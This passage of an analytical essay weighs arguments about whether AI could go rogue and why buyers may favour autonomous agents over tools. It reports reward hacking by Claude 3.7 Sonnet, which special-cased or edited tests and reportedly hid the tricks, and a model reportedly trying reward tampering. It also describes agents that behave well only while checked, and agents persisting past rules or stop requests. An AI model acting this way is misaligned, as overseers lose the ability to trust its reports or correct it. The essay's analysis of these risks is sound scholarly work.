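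Another objection is that brains are physical objects and computers can simulate physical objects. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the mind is entirely physical. But they argue that a simulation would need both equations for the brain and its surroundings and the exact starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles, and that nobody could ever obtain either. This seems right about copying a particular brain particle by particle, but few AI developers are trying to do that.

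Rapaport accepts for the sake of argument that the brain is a complex system, but disputes the second and fourth premises. Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They show that known mathematics cannot fully model a complex system, then cite eminent physicists who doubted that any future mathematics could. Before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, people could have said the same about much of physics.

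Rapaport's objection to the second premise is more damaging. People deal with a complex world using partial and often mistaken models of it, so a machine could presumably do so too. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that we can't reach the moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder is long enough. He also notes that a machine might rule the world even if it couldn't understand a pun.

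### What has happened to their predictions

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith reasoned that a machine with general intelligence would have to master human conversation, and that no machine could. To pass their test, a machine would have to discuss an open-ended range of topics without requiring any special effort from the person talking to it. They argued that conversations vary too much for any known kind of model, that there could never be enough examples to train on, and that much of what people mean goes unsaid.

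Chatbots now come close enough to this standard that the prediction has failed for most practical purposes. People talk to them about divorces, tax returns and medieval history in the same words they would use with a friend. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that no chatbot has mastered dialogue "in its full generality", but few humans have either. In their book, they expected machines to fail to understand puns and to answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Today's chatbots explain puns easily and usually recognise an emergency. They also held that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers without such a proof.

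In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will be unable to cope with text sequences absent from their training material. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem counts against this prediction, even if the dispute over where the method came from is never settled, because its agents had no published solution to copy. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has strict rules, unlike a conversation or a war. This would save their argument, but it would also concede that machines can do a large part of intellectual work.

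Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger case against the tests that companies use to advertise their models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. Its staff had checked 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct answers. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. When researchers built a harder test from code that was not public, leading models at first scored about 23 percent, compared with more than 70 percent on the old one. Landgrebe and Smith concede that such flaws show only that these tests cannot establish the machines' ability, not that the machines lack it.

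None of this counts against the argument's first premise, that the brain is a complex system, or its point that success in training guarantees nothing about situations unlike the training examples. But people who fear rogue agents will find little comfort in the second point, because they are partly afraid of machines that behave well in training and unpredictably elsewhere.

### Would learning to act like a human take too long?

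Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make another impossibility argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, in which case a program that behaves like a human could exist, but they argue that nobody could find such a program by machine learning because the search would take far too long.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. Ingenia can collect error-free examples of situations and of what humans do in them, can use any learning method that anyone ever invents, and knows that a suitable program exists. The task is also very easy to pass. Ingenia needs only a reasonable chance of finding a program, no larger than some fixed size, that picks a human response slightly more often than random guessing would. The proof that even this is infeasible goes as follows:

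1. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for this task.
2. Now consider a puzzle. Somebody supplies strings of ones and zeros, each with the label "yes" or "no", and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to say which.
3. Ingenia's method would solve the puzzle quickly. Ingenia could run it on some of the strings and check whether the resulting program beats a coin toss on new ones.
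4. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable, which means that the time needed grows so fast with the length of the strings that no computer could finish except in small cases. (This relies on the standard assumption that certain notoriously hard problems have no fast solution.)

Ingenia therefore has no such method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-level AI is not inevitable, that the performance of current systems "cannot scale up", and that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks human.

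In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds a gap at the third step. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, which is much more regular than the strings in the puzzle, because those can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail at the puzzle.

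Guerzhoy shows that the proof stays the same if one replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. If the proof worked, it would therefore show that no program can learn to label those photographs, which programs have done well since 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Defenders could reply that human behaviour has no such limits, because people can carry out almost any procedure, including encrypting a message so that nobody can predict the result. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary procedures in their heads. They usually need pen and paper, and a machine that was also given the intermediate steps might learn the procedure much more easily. He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is easy to learn, but the burden of proof lies with anyone who says that mathematics has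 settled the question.

Language models give another reason for doubt. Writing is a form of human behaviour, and these models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, which is all that the theorem requires of Ingenia. Van Rooij and colleagues expect the resemblance to disappear under rigorous testing, and write that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like is not testing it critically enough. That makes it hard to see what result could count against their view. Their prediction that performance would not scale up has also held up poorly since 2024, at least in mathematics and programming.

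Even if the proof were repaired, it would not refute the fear of machines with interests of their own, because it concerns machines that act like humans. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, and a machine could likewise learn to break into computers or manage money in ways no human would, which would make it more dangerous. The argument is still a useful warning that something can be possible in principle without being inevitable, or even feasible, in practice.

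### Would an intelligent machine want anything?

Slingerland, a scholar of Chinese thought, sees no reason in principle why machines could not match human intelligence, but the fear of them baffles him. In *Machines Aren't Thinking "About" Anything* (Slingerland, 2015), he writes that people imagine a thinking machine as a faster, cleverer version of themselves, when they should imagine "a really powerful, versatile screwdriver", which nobody expects to overthrow its owner. He argues that natural selection gave humans desires to win, dominate and control because these desires helped their ancestors pass on their genes. A machine has no such history, so any direction has to come from outside. He asks what an AI system would even do with the world if it took over. He does fear people with human drives who have powerful AI systems.

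Steven Pinker, quoted in Torres's *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017), complained that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," Pinker wrote, and he suggested that AI might just as naturally develop along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate. Yann LeCun has long argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence.

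*AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) takes much the same view of machines' intentions as Alva Noë, and adds that even their random behaviour reflects developers' decisions. When a system fails to serve its purpose, the manufacturer modifies it, as with any other tool.

Much of this is correct. Nobody has a good reason to expect machines to be jealous or to crave status, and films that give them such feelings are misleading. Pinker's remark about being smart is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Pinker and Bostrom draw opposite conclusions from it because they disagree about where a machine's goals will come from. A clever machine with no desires of its own is reassuring if people choose its goals carefully, but if goals can arise by accident, the thesis means that being intelligent will not lead the machine to correct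 them.

Torres replies to Pinker that builders destroy ant colonies to make room for a suburb, not because they hate ants. This answers the point about alpha males, but not Slingerland's main point, that a machine wants only what people build into it. Whether that is true depends on how people build machines.

### How training can produce a goal nobody chose

The developers of a modern AI system decide how to train it, and training determines most of what it does, whereas an engineer who makes a screwdriver decides the shape of every part. The developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. After each attempt at a task, reinforcement learning changes these values slightly to make actions that earned a high reward more likely. Over thousands or millions of attempts, any internal tendency that helps to produce rewarded actions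 grows stronger, whether or not the developers intended it.

Training is therefore a process of selection, although it selects for reward rather than surviving offspring. Slingerland is right that natural selection never acted on machines, but training could still give them a direction that nobody deliberately chose.

The outcome can differ from what the developers wanted in two main ways. The first is reward misspecification, in which they reward the wrong thing. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to writing a law with no loopholes. Legislators cannot list every case in advance, and people who would profit from a loophole work hard to find one.

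In the second, goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the system learns a proxy, something that merely went along with success in training, like the green exit signs in the robot's maze. In the classic example, from 2022, researchers trained a program, very simple by today's standards, to play a game where it needed keys to open chests. Picking up keys nearly always led to reward, so the program came to pursue keys as well as chests. When the researchers put it in a version with plenty of keys, it collected more than it could use and ignored the chests, although nobody had told it to value keys.

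Training could not correct this mistake while the two goals led to the same actions. Suppose one version of the agent seeks chests and another seeks keys, and in training each opens nine chests out of ten. Their scores are identical, so training does not favor the version the developers intended. A test under the same conditions would not tell them apart either. The difference appears only when conditions change, which may be after a company has sold the system.

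Developers could try to look inside the system instead, but researchers still struggle to identify a goal from billions of numbers. A capable system might also make the search harder, since, as Thorstad acknowledges, a machine that wanted to disempower humanity would gain little by revealing it.

Bengio and colleagues describe two further routes to unwanted goals. One is reward tampering, in which a system takes control of whatever calculates its reward and gives itself the maximum. They report that a leading developer has seen one model try this and fail. A system that cared about reward itself would have a reason to resist shutdown, though the agent that collected keys illustrates that not every trained system will care about reward.

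The other route is imitation, which bears directly on Slingerland's argument. Language models first learn by predicting text written by humans, who did evolve. Humans wrote about ambition, fear of death and lying to get out of trouble. A model that learns to continue such writing may pick up some of these tendencies without having evolved itself. Human writing also contains a great deal about kindness and keeping promises, so imitation alone does not show which tendencies will dominate.

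### Do more capable machines become more driven?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers about AI, think that training machines to succeed will tend to make them pursue goals. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they write that AI systems are "grown, not crafted" and get "more driven" as developers train them to be more effective.

An agent trained to repair large computer programs, for example, will run into missing files, misleading error messages and plans that fail. It gets no reward if it gives up at the first obstacle, but it sometimes succeeds if it looks for a way around, so training strengthens that habit. This can happen without anyone designing the agent to be ambitious. Customers want persistence, but the obstacle may sometimes be a rule, or a person who has asked the agent to stop.

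Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of behaviour that nobody requested comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2025. Programmers check software by running tests, such as giving a sorting program three lists and checking that it returns them in order. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes wrote code that returned the answers needed to pass the tests, instead of code that solved the problem, and sometimes changed the tests. Their explanation is that training rewards any cheating that goes undetected. Customers found the same tricks in their own projects, and one complained that the model had started hiding them in different files.

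Researchers call this reward hacking, and in this case it spread from training to ordinary work. The case also fits the claim that developers do not simply build their wishes into a machine, since neither Anthropic nor its customers wanted the cheating. It is weaker evidence that machines become driven in the stronger sense of pursuing one goal across many tasks. A model that cheats on tests whenever it can may have a bad habit rather than a plan, and taking shortcuts is in some ways the opposite of persistence.

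Thorstad thinks such examples give little support to the fear of catastrophe. Developers could easily give a machine a disastrous goal if they had to write it as a formula, but language models learn from text about nearly every area of human life and understand what people mean. He cites Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who argue that this understanding makes the models much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and leave the chests closed, it answered that this would be counterproductive because the game gave points for chests. He also argues that wider training leaves fewer situations that are new to a system, and that no known case of misgeneralisation is nearly as severe as a takeover would require.

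He is probably right that future machines will rarely make mistakes as crude as the key collector's. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not seem to have misunderstood anything. If it hid its shortcuts, as customers reported, the most likely explanation is that it had some grasp of what they wanted and did something else. Like the fraudster who knows why fraud is wrong, a system can understand an instruction and still put passing the test first.

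Wider training helps with this too, because developers can penalise the cheating they catch. The model learns honesty if they catch nearly all of it, but may learn concealment if they catch only the clumsy attempts. Some situations are also very hard to rehearse. Developers can test whether a model takes control of an imitation company network, but they cannot safely give it a real opportunity to seize power.

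## Why buyers want machines that act alone

A machine that picked up an unwanted goal in training could do much less harm if it only answered questions and a person decided what to do with each answer. If such tools could do everything buyers want, nobody would have a commercial reason to build agents that might go rogue.

### The case for tools

Holden Karnofsky argued for AI tools over agents in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to make advanced AI friendly to people. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* objects that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. Google Maps, his example of a tool, has no reason to trick a driver into taking a particular route. He thought practically all software could work as a tool. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, gave its own answers on television, but it could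 just as easily have displayed its best candidate answers with a score for each.

He expected much more intelligent systems to be tools by default too, since programmers could leave out the step that carries out an action. But he was not highly confident that this step could always be separated from the rest.

Some people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and stay ahead of other teams. He replied that anyone who did this would be ignoring common sense about safety, and would be unlikely to apply the institute's theories of friendliness. He thought the right response would be security measures that prevent people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair point against the institute, but Karnofsky concedes in making it that some people will want agents. He also assumes a reckless programmer who wants power, whereas most people who buy an agent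 just want a job done.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described how an economy might work without all-purpose agents. Companies would develop a growing range of separate AI services for tasks such as translation, spacecraft design and, eventually, the development of new services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Some services would still be agents. A driverless car, for example, acts without anyone approving each turn, but its job ends when the passenger gets out. Drexler therefore opposed general-purpose agents with open-ended goals, not all autonomy.

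His argument is mainly about incentives. People value AI systems for what they do, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single task requires every ability. If developers can produce a new service whenever somebody needs one, a machine that can do everything by itself adds nothing that a buyer would pay for. A laboratory looking for a cancer treatment, for example, would use separate systems to suggest experiments, run them, analyse the data and criticise the proposals, rather than telling one agent to cure cancer. People would oversee the steps where the law already requires it. Engineers could also test each part separately, which is much harder with one opaque agent.

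Drexler accepted that the need for speed would push people to give machines direct control of some decisions he called tactical, such as launching defensive missiles or trading shares. He saw little reason to hand over strategic decisions, which leave more time and have higher stakes, because a machine that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options to people. A strategy that calls for fast action can still be chosen slowly. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, although the strategy includes very fast counterstrikes.

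He thought that somebody would probably build general-purpose agents unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to. He also thought that AI services would make them easier to build.

Bengio and colleagues have made the most ambitious recent proposal for a tool, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Developers would train the system to explain what people say and do rather than imitate or please them, in the hope that it would not learn to deceive.

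Even a machine that only makes predictions can influence events. A forecast that one candidate will win an election, for example, may change how people vote. The proposed remedy is to have the system predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect, so that it can't gain accuracy by making its own forecasts come true.

Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for a Scientist AI. It could speed up research, including medical research, and help people develop more capable AI safely. It could also check the work of agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would do harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. This last use assumes that people will build agents despite the danger.

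They also explain how somebody could turn the Scientist AI into an agent. A user asks what to do next to reach some goal, does it, reports what happened and asks again. A short program could do all of this in the user's place. Karnofsky's tools could be turned into agents the same way, so they remain tools only as long as their users choose to stay involved.

### What it costs to keep a person involved

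Gwern gives two reasons why users will not choose to stay involved: agents act better than tools, and they learn better. The first reason starts from what people want. A driver asks for directions to get somewhere, and would usually prefer to get there without driving. An investor wants the profit from a trade more than advice about it. A tool leaves the buyer with work to do, and whoever does it may be the slowest part of the process.

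This is an application of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If engineers speed up one part of a process, the other parts take up a larger share of the total time, so speeding up that part further helps less and less.

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes. A machine works for 90 of them, and a person spends the other 10 checking and approving the result. Engineers then make the machine 100 times faster.

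| | With human approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 100 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Machine 100 times faster | 10.9 minutes | 0.9 minutes |

As machines get faster, a buyer gets a larger speedup by removing the person. The job is now about 9 times faster than it was at the start if the approval stays, and about 111 times faster without it. Dropping the approval saves 10 minutes with either machine, which is a modest improvement with the original one but makes the job 12 times faster with the new one. If the approval stays, no improvement to the machine can make the job more than 10 times faster than it was at the start.

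In some markets, the delay caused by human oversight is decisive. Gwern considers a trading program in which a human overseer accounts for half of the delay before each trade. Improving the program can at most double its speed, and competitors without an overseer will get to the best trades first.

In most businesses a 10-minute delay matters less, because several people can approve different jobs at once. The new machine could finish about 67 jobs an hour and one person can approve 6, so the company would need 11 or 12 people to keep up. It would then pay their wages instead of losing time, and as the machine gets cheaper, those wages become nearly the whole cost of each job.

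Paying people to approve a machine's actions is worthwhile only if they catch enough costly mistakes. If each approval takes 10 minutes of somebody's time, at a cost of £5, and approvers catch one serious mistake in every 1,000 jobs, approval saves money only if such a mistake would cost more than £5,000. It would make sense for large bank transfers but not for restaurant bookings. A company will also tend to count only its own losses, so it may drop an approval step that mainly protects other people.

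One compromise is to have people check only the riskiest jobs. If one job in 20 goes to a person, the average time is 1.4 minutes, about 71 times faster than at the start, so the buyer keeps most of the speed. But this works only if somebody can tell in advance which jobs are risky, and an agent that was hiding something would try to make its jobs look routine.

Human approval can also become a worthless formality. Gwern describes how the human role shrank in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. As the programs improved, the humans mostly picked from the moves the programs suggested. By around 2007, players increasingly lost games through their own errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves in advance.

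Chess suits machines unusually well because the rules never change and everybody can see who won. But in medicine, a doctor who approves a treatment plan may know something the machine doesn't, such as that the patient lives alone and will forget to take the pills. Still, people who approve hundreds of good suggestions in a row tend to stop reading them carefully, and they lose the skill that made their approval valuable. A buyer who notices this has another reason to remove the people who approve the machine's suggestions.

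### Do agents also learn better?

Gwern argues, second, that a tool will be less intelligent than an agent as well as less convenient, because a system learns more from data it chooses than from data it is given.

Statisticians have long known this. In an ordinary medical trial, researchers decide beforehand how many patients to treat. In a sequential trial, they look at the results as they come in and can often stop after treating a fraction of that number. Trials that compare several treatments can also improve by moving patients to the treatments whose effects are hardest to measure. According to Gwern, such designs can be more efficient than dividing the patients evenly by 50 percent or more.

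Neural networks also work better when they can make choices. Many advances in translation and image recognition came from attention mechanisms, which let a network focus its calculations on the parts of a text or picture that matter most for the answer.

Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always limit itself to giving answers and do as well as a tool, and when other actions would help, it can take them and do better. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has had enough experience to learn when not to act. The proof also compares only performance, whereas people who prefer tools mostly do so for safety.

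Much of this evidence is weaker than it seems. A translation program chooses which words to focus on, but that choice stays inside the computer. A person still decides what to do with the translation, so the program is a tool. The argument is stronger where learning requires action in the outside world, such as running an experiment or trying out a repair.

Karnofsky answered that in those cases a tool could tell its users which data it needed and why, and they could collect the data themselves. Over time, they could stop reviewing the requests that had proved harmless. This would work well for an experiment that takes a month, but badly for a programming system that has to run a piece of code several hundred times to find a fault, because nobody wants to approve each run. The learning advantage of machines that act alone therefore matters most where human approval was already too slow.

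### Agents that nobody set out to buy

An economy could fill up with agents even if few buyers cared about autonomy for its own sake. The simplest reason is that many valuable tasks require planning. Negotiating with suppliers or running an advertising campaign involves predicting what each action will lead to, choosing one, and changing course when it fails. A buyer who wants a machine to do the whole task therefore needs one that can plan.

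This seems to be the strongest reason to expect agents, but people have often guessed wrong about which tasks need human-like planning. Translation once seemed to require a broad understanding of human affairs and the intentions behind a text, but programs became good at it without doing anything that looks much like pursuing a goal.

Price may matter as much as usefulness. Suppose a company wants to automate 100 office tasks. A separate narrow system for each task would cost $2 million, or $200 million in total. A general agent would cost $50 million, plus $100,000 to adapt it to each task, or $60 million in total. Even if narrow systems could do every task, the company will probably buy the agent because it is cheaper, and will get a machine that can plan and act whether or not it needed one.

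Training a system on hard problems may also teach it to plan, even if its developers only wanted it to answer questions. They might not be able to tell whether this had happened.

The same thing happens in a more ordinary way when people connect several tools. A restaurant chain might use one program to forecast demand, another to draft orders and a third to check them against the budget, while a manager reads the orders and sends them. One busy week, the manager links the third program directly to the suppliers' websites. The chain now has an agent that buys food, although none of its parts is an agent and nobody decided to acquire one. Drexler warned that linked services could develop unintended, agent-like behaviour and called for more research on how to avoid it.

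### Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, tries to estimate how much autonomy would be worth to a whole economy. It compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI systems can do any job at least as well as a person, without supervision, and can help make more of themselves.

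The two economies produce goods and services according to these formulas:

Tool World: *Y* = *K*<sup>α</sup> × (*A* × *L*<sub>H</sub>)<sup>1−α</sup>

Agent World: *Y* = *K*<sup>α</sup> × [*A* × (*L*<sub>H</sub> + ω*L*<sub>AI</sub>)]<sup>1−α</sup>

*Y* is total output, *K* is the stock of buildings, machines and other capital, and *A* is the level of technology. *L*<sub>H</sub> is the number of human workers and *L*<sub>AI</sub> is the number of AI agents. ω is the number of human workers one agent is worth, which Sytsma varies from 1 to 10. The exponent α, set at 0.35, determines how much capital contributes compared with labour.

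The formulas differ only in the term for AI labour. If there were one agent for each human worker and each agent did the work of one person, effective labour would double, and output would rise by about 57 percent with the same capital and technology. If each agent did the work of 10 people, output would be almost five times as large as without agents.

The human workforce grows by less than 1 percent a year in both worlds. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware society buys, and the price of that hardware falls by 15 percent a year until it reaches a floor. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can also grow faster than the amount of hardware.

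Agents also speed up research, which raises *A*. This matters because new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so an economy needs more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive, but the number of researchers still depends on the number of people.

Nobody knows the true values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations.

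| | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, mean of all runs | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Yearly growth, median run | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean output in 2045 (an economy without AI = 1) | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, and by 2.6 points in the median run. By 2045 its output is on average about 3.6 times that of Tool World, but a minority of runs with explosive growth raises that average a lot. A gap of 2.6 points, compounded over 20 years, would make Agent World only about 1.7 times as large. In about 2 percent of the runs Tool World does slightly better, because the agents are inefficient and there is too little hardware to run many of them.

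The model's assumptions largely determine which world grows faster. Growth in Tool World depends on the number of people and growth in Agent World does not, so Sytsma calls the direction of the result unsurprising. The model also defines tools narrowly, as things that help researchers but do not directly increase what anyone else produces. It leaves out cases such as an office worker who approves jobs that a machine has made nine times faster. The real gap between agents and good tools is therefore probably smaller than in the model.

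An even more important assumption is that somebody has solved alignment. Every agent in the model works reliably for human ends, and none causes an accident or has to be shut down. The extra 3.8 points are therefore what autonomy might add if nothing goes wrong. Sytsma acknowledges this and adds that the case for Tool World becomes stronger if people cannot align agents reliably.

However, this may not make the model much worse at predicting what people will buy. Investors act on the profits they expect, and many probably assume the agents will work as advertised.

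Sytsma also estimates how much the safety of Tool World would have to be worth to make up for the growth lost until 2045. He puts it at 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output, depending on how much society dislikes risk. He considers this a fairly low bar, since preventing human extinction would be worth far more. But the incentive to hurry is also strong. In the median run, if agents can start to multiply a year earlier, the gain is worth about 60 percent of a year's output.

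In the model, growth barely improves when agents make up less than a quarter of all researchers. When they make up 90 percent or more, Agent World is growing at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045. But in most of the runs that reach 90 percent, agents were cheap and plentiful to begin with, so these runs do not show what a country would gain by replacing more of its human researchers with agents that are expensive or mediocre.

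### Advisers instead of agents

The model treats human and AI labour as perfect substitutes, so an employer can always replace one with enough of the other. Sytsma notes, however, that studies of existing AI suggest people and AI are more productive together. If this remains true, human workers will still limit growth in Agent World, and the advantage of agents will be much smaller.

The economist Daron Acemoglu has long argued that AI would do more good by advising workers than by replacing them. An electrician facing an unfamiliar fault, for example, could use a program that suggests likely causes based on descriptions of thousands of faults. The two would do better together than either would alone, because the electrician can see the wiring and knows that the house flooded last winter. Sytsma also cites a paper in which Acemoglu and Lensman find that when a technology could bring large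 gains but might cause a disaster, it can be best to adopt it gradually and learn about the risks along the way.

This is a good argument about what society should want, but companies may still prefer agents. Suppose a worker costs £40,000 a year and produces £60,000 worth of goods. With an AI adviser that costs £2,000, the worker produces £75,000, and the company keeps £33,000. An agent that costs £10,000 and produces only £50,000 leaves the company with £40,000. The company makes more money with the agent, even though the worker and adviser together would produce 50% more. Whether society loses depends largely on what the worker does next, which is part of the separate fear of job loss.

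Different numbers could easily lead to the opposite choice. If the adviser raised the worker's output to £85,000, the company would keep the worker. Companies are most likely to choose advisers where the job requires knowledge that is hard to put into a computer, or where customers want to deal with a person.

### What buyers have chosen so far

As of late 2026, agents are on sale to the public and write much of the leading laboratories' code. It is no longer plausible that practically all useful software will wait for a person to approve its actions.

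Drexler correctly predicted that AI would reach most people as a large number of services and that it would speed up AI research itself. He also expected little demand for general-purpose systems, which was wrong, at least if one counts the agents now on sale. These agents are more general than the bounded services he had in mind, although most still work on tasks that a user gives them.

The main omission from his report was the large general model. He published the report in early 2019, just before it became clear how much a single language model could learn from ordinary text. Developers now spend enormous sums training one model and then adapt it cheaply to many tasks, as in the example of the 100 office tasks. The program that explains a tax form and the agent that repairs software may be the same model with different instructions.

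A company can turn such a model into an agent mostly by giving it access to files, a web browser or a bank account, and running a program that repeatedly prompts it for its next step. Drexler had expected general-purpose agents to require conceptual breakthroughs, which was one reason he thought developers would prefer services. Building so many products on the same model also creates a risk that separate narrow systems would not have. If the original model has picked up an unwanted tendency, every product built on it may have the same one.

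His distinction between tactical and strategic decisions has held up better. Programming consists of many small steps, and running the code quickly shows whether each one works, so a person who approved every step would add a lot of delay and catch few mistakes. Somebody still has to decide what the program is for, and that decision is rarely urgent. The popularity of programming agents is therefore weak evidence that company boards will want machines to choose their strategy.

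Demand for machines that act alone is not evidence that anyone wants a machine with interests of its own. A freight company that lets its agent make payments without approval is trying to save time and wages, and it would pay nothing extra for an agent with its own plans for the money.

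## Why anyone would build a machine that serves itself

A machine that serves itself is worth less to a buyer than a loyal one, because it spends some of its effort on its own ends and may one day act against its owner. A company that deliberately built such a machine would be making a worse product and endangering itself.

Daniel Dennett thought engineers should leave such motives out. In *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?*, he says that people are "much better off with tools than with colleagues". He thought a machine could be just as competent without a drive to exist or to beat others. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman 2019), a public conversation with the philosopher David Chalmers, Dennett compared many imaginable AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic. Engineers could build one, but it would cost too much and nobody needs it.

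John McCarthy, the computer scientist often credited with naming artificial intelligence, gave similar advice for decades. In a draft article, *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), he asked who would want "a bunch of whining robots" that people had to jail for bad behaviour. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995, in a section reprinted in the 2011 blog post *Giving Artificial Intelligence the (Freudian) Slip*), he argued that an intelligent robot would not develop human-like emotions by itself. Anger, for example, fills a person's mind with ways to attack someone, and a designer would have to make a special effort to build anything similar. McCarthy also warned against letting a robot come to value its subgoals for their own sake, as children do with ideas of good and bad that they first learned to please their parents.

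McCarthy's short story *The Robot and the Baby* (2004) imagines a law against giving robots desires of their own, though "some romantics" still demand robots that have them. A neglectful mother tells her household robot to love her baby. The robot calculates from the values in its program that saving the baby's life by pretending to love it outweighs the rule against imitating a person by 0.002. It puts on a doll-like face and a soft voice, and later refuses to hand the baby to the police because the mother has not authorised it. Investigators read the robot's reasoning line by line and find that raising a single number by 0.05 would prevent a repeat.

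The robot has no desires and still surprises everyone, but people can find out why and correct it. McCarthy's advice not to put motives in suits machines like this, whose designers write down every motive. Dennett told Chalmers that people could instead make an agent by letting it learn and evolve from the bottom up. In that case, he said, "we will not be in control", and people would not decide how much autonomy it had. In 2019 he thought this was far off, but developers have since made their agents largely by training. Training can produce goals that nobody chose, so McCarthy's advice is no longer enough.

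Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, sees a contradiction in people wanting a machine that needs no supervision and surpasses human understanding, yet remains a loyal servant. He thinks there is little room, if any, between a tool that falls short of this and an independent creature with its own values. This seems too strong, because acting without supervision is different from having ends of one's own. But he is right that an owner who cannot follow what a machine is doing has to trust that it is loyal.

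### Telling a loyal agent from a convincing one

Suppose a freight company tries out two AI agents for a month, and both keep perfect accounts. One has the goal its makers intended, while the other behaves well because it expects the managers to check. The company would pay far more for the loyal agent, but it can't tell which one that is.

Economists call this a problem of hidden quality. In 1970 George Akerlof explained how it can ruin a market, using the example of used cars, whose sellers know about faults that buyers can't see. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies his reasoning to AI agents that hire other agents from public directories. An agent that advertises skill with contracts may return a neat summary of some clauses, but the agent that hired it can't tell how reliable it is.

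Some invented numbers show how such a market fails. A loyal agent is worth £20,000 a year to a buyer, and a doubtful one £8,000, after allowing for the harm it may do. A loyal agent costs £15,000 to supply because it needs careful training and testing, while a doubtful one costs £6,000. If half the agents on sale are loyal, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, £14,000. At that price the careful suppliers lose money and leave. Buyers then realise that only doubtful agents remain and pay no more than £8,000. They end up with doubtful agents, although they wanted loyal ones and would have paid enough to cover their cost.

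Better information would prevent this. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) uses a simulated market of good and bad AI systems to study how disclosure affects what people choose, and notes that full disclosure solves the problem because users can then choose by true quality. A label can state how often a system answers correctly, but nobody yet knows how to measure loyalty well enough to include it.

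Buyers who can't judge a product's quality directly usually rely on signalling, screening and reputation, but all three work less well for AI agents. A car dealer can signal quality with a warranty, which is cheap to offer on a car the dealer knows to be sound, but an AI company may not know whether its own agent is loyal. Buyers can screen agents by testing them, but an agent may behave well during a test. Reputation depends on past failures coming to light. If an agent would betray its owner only when a rare opportunity arose, perhaps once in ten years, a month's trial would have less than a 1 percent chance of including one, and the agent would have an excellent reputation until the opportunity came.

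After the purchase, the owner has what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent whose aims may differ and whose actions the principal cannot fully observe. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. The company can't read an employee's mind when hiring or watch every worker all day. The paper argues that owners of AI agents will often be in the same position, because watching an agent closely would cost more than the agent is worth.

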